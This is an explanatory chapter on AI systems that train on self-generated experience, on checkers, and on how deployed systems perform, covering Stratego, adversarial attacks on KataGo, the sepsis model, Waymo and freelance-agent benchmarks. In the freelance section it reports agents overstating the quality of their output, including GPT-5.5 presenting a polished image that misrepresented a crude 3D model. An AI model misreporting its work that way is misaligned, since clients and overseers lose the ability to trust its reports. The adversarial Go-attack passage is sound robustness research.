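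## Discoveries and training on self-generated experience

Better operating settings let a model use more of the abilities already in its weights. Changing the weights takes more training, and human examples are a poor guide for a system meant to do better than people. The system can instead generate its own examples. It proposes moves, programs or proofs, a checker separates the successes from the failures, and training makes the successes more likely. What the system learns then depends on what it proposes and which successes the checker can detect.

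### Learning Stratego without human games

Board games suit this method because the rules determine who has won. In self-play, a program plays both sides, and training makes it more likely to choose the moves that led to wins.

Stratego was long one of the hardest games for computers. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and a piece is revealed only when it fights. There are over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that started with no knowledge of human play and finished 163 million games against itself.

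In games with hidden information, programs trained by self-play tend to cycle through the same strategies. If a program usually hides its flag on the left, its opponent learns to attack on the left, so the program switches to the right, and the opponent follows. Ataraxos avoids this with a penalty that keeps its play partly random. Early in training, the penalty is strong and the program changes its strategy in large steps. Later, both the penalty and the steps get smaller.

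Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. A third, the belief network, learns from finished self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in a real match, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against them, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best.

Ataraxos, a Stratego program, beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer in a 20-game series, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to search for weaknesses in the program's strategy, which stayed fixed. Training cost a few thousand dollars. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, had trained for two to three months on 1,024 chips without reaching that level, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Self-play has also produced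 a superhuman player of Generals.io, an online strategy game. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Self-play works well partly because the opponent is always the right strength. A program playing its equal wins about half its games, so the results keep separating better moves from worse ones. The opponent improves at the same rate, so nobody has to adjust the difficulty.

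Games that a program generates still form a training distribution. In one test, Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones. The program then improved much less, partly because the move network had adapted to opponents who place their pieces at random. Human opponents also reach positions that self-play doesn't. To prepare the belief network for these positions, the researchers randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard way to make a network less dependent on specific details of its examples.

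### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Go programs show how badly this can fail. KataGo, the strongest freely available one, learned by self-play and is far better than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose, and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

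The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. Extra search helped only partly, as the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million search steps per move.

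The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to amateurs. A program's results against ordinary opponents therefore don't show how badly it can do against an unusual one. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

In theory, self-play should have prevented this. Idealised versions converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proof assumes that the program eventually finds every useful reply. A real program mostly encounters positions that its own style of play leads to.

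Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was a change KataGo's developer had already made to its training, starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with such rings. The resulting versions resisted the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker that used a larger ring won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another attacker beat a slightly older version with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

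For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat the attackers from the first eight rounds. But at 512 search steps per move, it lost 81% of its games to a fresh attacker that again used a ring of stones and was trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo.

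For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, and the ring attack beat the transformer too. This rules out the old network design as the cause. They think self-play itself is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an equal with the same habits may learn a way of judging groups that works for nearly every shape except rings. Each defence taught KataGo about particular rings, whereas amateurs can grasp the general idea from a short explanation.

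These defences date from 2024, so they don't show whether the newest version would resist attack. KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with the help of a two-stone handicap. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so the match provides little evidence about how KataGo handles rings.

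The game of Nim poses another problem besides missing positions. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning strategy has been known for over a century. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, a player who leaves an even number of ones in every column can always win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, or 011, 100 and 101, the middle column has a single one. Taking two objects from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every column even.

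The rule for who wins a Nim position is short, but adding one object to any heap can change the winner, so similar positions are a poor guide to each other. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained a program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess and Go, to play Nim, and found that adjusting the training settings did little to help. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AIs game playing still has flaws research shows*, the training could work on small boards, but the program missed winning moves, and its predictions came close to random as the board grew. Self-play can generate unlimited games of Nim, but they don't help if the network can't find the rule behind them.

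Researchers in open-ended learning deliberately look for a learner's gaps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a training method that varies both the opponent and the surroundings. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of levels on which the learner has high regret, meaning that it scores well below an estimate of what was achievable. Training then concentrates on these pairs. Laser tag levels gradually gained more walls, and racing tracks gained sharper turns. Samvelyan tested the racing agents on Formula 1 circuits they had not trained on. Another of Samvelyan's methods divides a simulated football pitch into 160 zones and searches each for situations that a trained team handles badly, such as an offside.

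MAESTRO addresses the weakness that the Go attack exposed, because its learner can't train against only one familiar opponent. But it varies only the features its designers made variable, so if the laser-tag world has no doors, the agent won't learn to open them.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Ataraxos had no prior training, so all its skill came from self-play. A language model has already been pretrained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

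In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, for different values of $k$. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts, sometimes hundreds.

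A small example illustrates their inference. Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before training, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 of those 80 and no chance of solving any other problem.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 45.0% |
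| 5 | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 50.0% |

A user with one attempt would much prefer the trained model. But training did not enable the model to solve any new problems, even occasionally, and the model could no longer solve 30 that it had sometimes solved before. On this reading, reinforcement learning improved an existing ability but somewhat narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

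Yue and colleagues also found that the original models gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the original models could already produce them. Six reinforcement learning methods produced similar results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

High values of $k$ can mislead, because a model may reach the right answer by luck. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in one well-known competition, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the original model had produced at least one sound solution for most of these problems. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

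A harder objection is that whether a model "already" had an ability depends on how many attempts one is willing to make. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, including every correct proof. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to 90%, the original model could have produced the solution, but in practice nobody would have seen it.

The replies mostly changed how the models were trained. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. They used a wide mix of problems, including logic puzzles, and a penalty that stopped the model from changing too abruptly. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it had. One of these was boxnet, a planning puzzle not used in the reinforcement learning. The gains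 were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematical tests, where it was already strong, the results resembled those of Yue and colleagues more closely, with little or no gain at high $k$.

Even so, no one knew exactly what the model in *ProRL* had learned in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled this more closely by inventing operations on strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to solve problems with more nested operations than any it had trained on. It did not learn to do this from reinforcement learning on single operations or from imitating correct solutions to the nested problems. The skill of nesting operations also carried over to a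 number puzzle if the model already knew the puzzle's basic steps.

Zhang, Neubig and colleagues (2025) also controlled the pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Reinforcement learning raised even pass@128, but only on problems slightly beyond what the model could already do. It transferred an ability to a new setting if about 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if almost none did. This agrees with the 2026 theorem on outcome-based rewards, in which training stalls if every problem is far too hard for the model.

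The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues were right about the common training methods of early 2025, but their results don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine known steps in ways that the original model almost never produced. No experiment discussed here shows that it can teach a model steps that were missing from pretraining.

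### A disproof in plane geometry

Open problems in mathematics are a good place to look for answers that no human example contained, because they have no published solution to copy. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture that grew out of this question. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

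A square grid with unit spacing gives slightly fewer than $2n$ pairs. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the same grid. The point $(8,1)$ is $\sqrt{65}$ from the origin, because $64+1=65$, and so is $(7,4)$, because $49+16=65$. Changing signs and swapping coordinates gives 16 such points. If the grid is shrunk until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes one unit, every point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has nearly $8n$ pairs.

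The number 65 works because of how its prime factors behave in the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2=-1$. There, 5 splits into $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 into $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying gives a point at the right distance:

$$(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i,\qquad (2+i)(3-2i)=8-i.$$

Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, so using $5\times13\times17=1105$ gives 32 neighbours. But the distance also grows, so the grid has to be larger. With the best balance, the number of pairs is about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, which would rule out any fixed gain in the exponent.

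The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with number systems of higher dimension. In a system of dimension $2d$, a suitable prime splits into $d$ pairs, which gives $2^d$ choices instead of two. The numbers in such a system correspond to points in $2d$-dimensional space, and the proof projects these points onto a plane. It uses differences that have length one in each of $d$ separate planes, so they still have length one after the projection.

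The number of points also grows exponentially with $d$, but now at a rate that matches the growth in neighbours. Suppose an arrangement has $n=1000^d$ points and each has $2^d$ neighbours. Since $1000^{0.1}$ is about 2, each point has about $n^{0.1}$ neighbours, and this exponent doesn't shrink as $d$ increases. The real gain is smaller because many of the choices are unusable, but with enough suitable primes some fixed gain remains. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that the exponent for the number of pairs can be at least 1.014. Even for $10^{100}$ points, a gain of 0.014 multiplies the number of pairs by only about 25, so a computer search through small arrangements was unlikely to reveal it.

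The argument requires infinitely many such systems, with ever larger $d$, in which the same small primes split completely and the numbers don't become too sparse. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that such families exist, from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich on infinite class field towers.

Nearly every ingredient of the proof was already known. Erdős had used factorisation in the Gaussian integers, and the theory of the larger systems was standard among number theorists. The new idea was to let the dimension grow instead of adding more primes in a fixed dimension, and to see that class field towers made this possible. Few people who worked on distances in the plane had reason to use those towers. The proof recombines familiar steps, as in the experiments with letter strings, but expert mathematicians had not found this combination in 80 years.

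### Do models mainly find counterexamples?

One successful proof could be luck. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Mentions measure fame rather than difficulty, but many people have tried to solve the famous problems, so it's unlikely that most of the 32 were easy but neglected.

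In djbinder's analysis of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the common suspicion that AI has an advantage only at finding counterexamples, where a program can try far more candidates than a person and one success disproves a general claim. If that kind of search explained most of the AI successes, one would expect the AI share to be larger than the human share.

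The label also covers very different kinds of work. The unit distance result is a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, but nobody could have reached it by testing one arrangement after another. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Disproving it means proving that faster methods exist, which is very different from finding an unusual number.

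djbinder's count can't show how the models reached their results, or how many failed attempts lay behind each one. It does make it hard to maintain that models only reproduce what is in their training text, since for these problems the text contained no answer.

### What a reliable checker contributes

Failed attempts matter much less in mathematics than elsewhere, because proofs can be checked. A proof assistant such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic, so a model that produces a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts is useful, provided someone can pay for the attempts.

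With an unreliable checker, the same model would be nearly useless. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts by mistake. If it accepts every correct attempt, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 and $f$ is 1%, a checker that is right 99% of the time would pass about a hundred wrong proofs for every correct one. Training on what passes would mostly reinforce mistakes, especially the kinds the checker misses.

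A perfect checker can evaluate only what the system gives it. The rules of Go correctly determined the winner of every KataGo self-play game, but this didn't reveal the problem with rings because the games rarely tested it. Similarly, a proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement someone typed in, but not whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant or whether the result is worth having.

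Many tasks have no such checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. By "open-ended" they mean roughly that a task has no agreed test of success, not that it can keep producing new and learnable results. Legal strategy and much paid freelance work are open-ended in their sense.

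Such a gap arises because a checker helps twice on verifiable tasks, by selecting the best attempt during use and by supplying the reward in training. Neither benefit is fully available on open-ended tasks. Developers can use another model as the judge, but then the formula applies, and nobody knows its $f$ exactly.

How wide the gap will become is less certain. Part of it may come from measurement, since progress is easier to demonstrate on tasks with right or wrong answers. Skills learned on verifiable tasks may also transfer to other tasks, as nesting did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, though both tasks there were checkable. Many tasks are also partly checkable. For example, the laboratory's agent could automatically confirm the number of rows in its spreadsheet, but a scientist would have to judge whether the measurements made sense.

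### Training on generated sequences

Pretraining usually depends on human text, even when later stages of training don't. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), by a team at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, describes an attempt to pretrain without it. A generator writes small programs that output sequences of symbols, and a learner tries to predict the next symbol. The two train together, and the generator gets better at producing sequences the learner can learn from.

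To test whether the generator improved, the researchers collected about 4.2 million programs from successive stages of its training, up to a chosen point, and trained a new learner with one million weights on them. They repeated this for different end points with the same amount of training. Including later programs gave the learner more structure to extract and made it better at predicting real text, audio and images, which it had never been given. The generator also produced recognisable mathematical sequences much earlier than random programs would be expected to.

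The paper compared self-play with training on artificial grammars, which produce nested phrases somewhat like those of human language. The grammars were better preparation for text and code, while self-play was much better for images, music, audio and speech. As one would expect from the no-free-lunch results, data designed to resemble language helps with language, and a broader mix helps a little with many things. Models trained on the grammars or on random programs failed the paper's tests of in-context learning.

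*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a model on artificial data from a fixed program rather than from a generator that learns. For each training sequence, the program creates a new "language" by randomly choosing how a set of hidden quantities influence one another over time, then converts some of those quantities into symbols. No language occurs twice, so memorising one doesn't help, and the model can predict the next symbol only by working out the rules from the symbols so far. In the regression experiments, a transformer began to solve new tasks once it had trained on enough different ones, and this program can generate an unlimited number of languages.

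Generated data can therefore teach a model how to find patterns but not facts about the world, a limit the Tel Aviv and Stanford researchers stressed, according to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026). A program can generate every possible sequence of digits without indicating which one is the boiling point of ethanol. In the laboratory example, the data in each file began four bytes late because the instrument's maker had chosen that layout. A model trained on any number of artificial file formats might have found the error faster, but it would still have needed the maker's documentation or the files themselves.

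This limit doesn't apply to mathematics or games, whose facts follow from their axioms or rules. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to work where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. For a drug trial or a negotiation, building the simulator may be most of the problem, and a system trained in an inaccurate one will learn to succeed in the simulator, which may not work in reality.

### New answers and new kinds of task

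All these systems found new answers, but people had set nearly all the tasks. Ataraxos, which found a way of playing Stratego that beat the best human player, can't play chess. Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to the Chinese game *dou dizhu*, but they trained a separate system with new weights for each.

The unit distance result is different because it came from a language model, which can work on many subjects besides geometry. Here too, the question came from a person, Erdős, and mathematicians already agreed on what would count as an answer. The model connected two fields to reach one. That is a much larger step than finding a new move in a board game, but proving theorems was a familiar kind of task, with many examples in any large collection of text.

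A new kind of task would be one for which training included neither examples nor a test of success. Learning to play *Earthborne Rangers* from its rulebook is closer to being a new kind of task than proving a famous conjecture is, although the proof is far harder. Difficulty and novelty are separate, so a system that is superhuman on a hard but familiar kind of problem can still be mediocre on an easy, unfamiliar one.

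MAESTRO and the sequence generator go some way towards inventing tasks, because both keep producing new problems from which a learner can improve. But MAESTRO's problems all take place in a world whose rules people wrote, and the generator's all consist of predicting the next symbol. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask, and a model that solved 32 famous problems would not have shown that it could propose a new one.

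## What deployed systems show

Systems in everyday use encounter conditions that no researcher thought to test. Unlike games and proofs, however, hospitals and city streets have no rules that settle whether an attempt succeeded, and researchers can't repeat the same events with one condition changed. Deployed systems also differ in how far they can adapt. A hospital risk score applies the same function to every patient, a driverless car responds to its surroundings but only drives, and a general agent may have to do tasks as different as designing a ring and editing a film.

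### A risk score for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Like the spam filter, it adds up weighted inputs, and its weights don't change in use. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

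Sepsis prediction scores are usually evaluated by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals.

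Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, but only about 12% of those involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

This looks like a clear case of distribution shift, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so counting scores from after the order credits the model with the doctor's insight. The Michigan team excluded those scores.

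The first version's AUC also varied across other hospitals' evaluations, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The table also gives the alert threshold each system would need to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, and the share of alerts that would be correct at that threshold.

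| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The last column gives the number of patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore their scores, so in practice the model can't help with these patients.

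The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the second version did better at every one. Even so, one hospital's threshold could work badly at another. At Oregon's threshold of 29, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more common at large specialist centres. The AUC may also depend on how many patients are easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits ended without admission, and these mostly healthier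 patients are easier to tell from those with sepsis. A hospital with many brief visits can therefore have a high AUC even if the model is no better at classifying its harder cases. MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, had a median stay of about five hours, compared with about 22 at Michigan.

Dutta and colleagues also tested the same model on the same patients under three standard definitions of sepsis, and the AUCs were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is almost as large as the one between Wong and colleagues' four health systems, which all used the same definition. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in 2021 could therefore have come from differences in the definition, although the two studies tested different versions of the model.

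### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. So many cars did this at once that a backlog of requests formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

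A small increase in demand can cause this kind of failure even when every car follows its usual procedure. Suppose the people who answer such requests can handle 40 a minute. Cars hardly wait when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. By the company's account, the main problem was an operating setting that no longer suited the size of the fleet. This is plausible, but videos of stationary cars can't confirm it, because a car that had misjudged an intersection would have looked much the same as one waiting for confirmation.

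During the power outage, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began sending all its cars a software update that gives them information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. The cars responded to their surroundings throughout the outage, but engineers worked out what to change afterwards.

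The update deals specifically with power cuts. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what would have happened in an earthquake (California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025)). An earthquake might knock out traffic signals, damage roads and disrupt communications all at once, and information about the power cut would help only with the signals.

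The cars' failures during that Saturday's outage are only part of their record. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety", though its account of the outage gives no crash rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the early safety records of autonomous vehicles as "promising". As with the cyclone forecasts, a good average can hide poor performance in a rare event. Blocked streets are also a different kind of failure from a crash, though they are serious for an ambulance.

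### General agents doing freelance work

A driverless car only has to drive. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on many kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, music and data analysis. It uses 240 projects that people had already done for money, most of them collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

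The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which at least two of them find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Of the work the agents submitted, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% included corrupted files and 14.8% was inconsistent, with some work in more than one category. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

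A client would notice most of these faults when opening the files. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check their work and fix their mistakes, especially when checking requires looking, listening or operating a program. The agents did better on reports, simple sound editing, image generation and code for interactive charts.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents were still too optimistic about their own output in a later round of tests on the same projects. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

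The earliest scores also reflected the agents' working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 didn't run on the test's Linux desktop. Another harness steered agents towards a particular video generator, so their work had that generator's problems with lettering. But with more time and software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so these conditions can explain only part of the low scores.

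In the later round, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. This rise reflects new weights, better tools, more time and larger budgets, and the published scores don't separate their effects. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a model that "questions and verifies its own work", which would address the weakness that Mazeika and colleagues identified, but no experiment has tested whether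 this caused the improvement.

How long a project takes a professional is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

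The projects are also more self-contained than most jobs. They exclude work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and the brief and files contain everything the agent needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Why a high average may not be enough

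For a client who can reject bad work and order it again, the average success rate may be the number that matters most. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, while pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Two agents can have the same average success rate but very different values of pass^k and pass@k. For example, one agent might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

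| | 90% chance on every task | Nine tasks always, one never |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

The second agent is easier to use safely, because its owner can find out which task it fails and give that task to someone else. Rerunning a task helps only with the first agent.

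These figures are for repeated attempts at one task. For eight different tasks picked at random, both agents have a 43% chance of a perfect record unless something links the runs. A shared cause of failure provides such a link. Suppose a tool is broken on 5% of days and every run on those days fails. To average 90% overall, the agent must succeed about 94.7% of the time on the other days. The chance that eight runs on one day all succeed is then

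$$0.95 \times 0.947^8 \approx 0.62.$$

Shared causes of failure here raise the chance that all eight runs succeed above the 43% expected for independent runs, but they also raise the chance that all eight fail from one in a hundred million to at least 5%. A fleet of cars that share the same software and the same queue for help has this pattern of risk, which is hard to see from the fleet's average performance.

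Error correction improves the odds of success if the agent or someone else notices the error. Suppose a checker catches 80% of failed runs, never rejects a good one, and allows one retry with an independent 90% chance of success. The success rate rises to $0.9 + 0.1\times0.8\times0.9 = 0.972$, and the chance of eight successes in a row rises to about 80%. If the checker catches only 20% of failures, that chance is about 50%. If the agent failed because it misread the instructions, it will probably misread them again, so a retry adds almost nothing.

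A checker that is itself a model may also accept bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so people rejected at least 65% of what the judge accepted. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, which made it more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to deliver a particular piece of work.

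### Repeating the same task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistent agents are. They tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model attempted 165 web and file tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, five times each. Where possible, they set the sampling temperature to zero, so that most of the remaining variation would come from sources such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers.

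If a model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of its runs at a task, its consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures only how predictable the outcome is.

Consistency was low for every model. An agent that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Across 24 months of model releases, a broader reliability score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

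The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. Many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request, as a customer might by writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Because an ordinary request can still cause a failure, a user can't judge the risk by how unusual a request seems.

Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. If an agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its estimates are accurate on average but don't help a user decide which answers to check.

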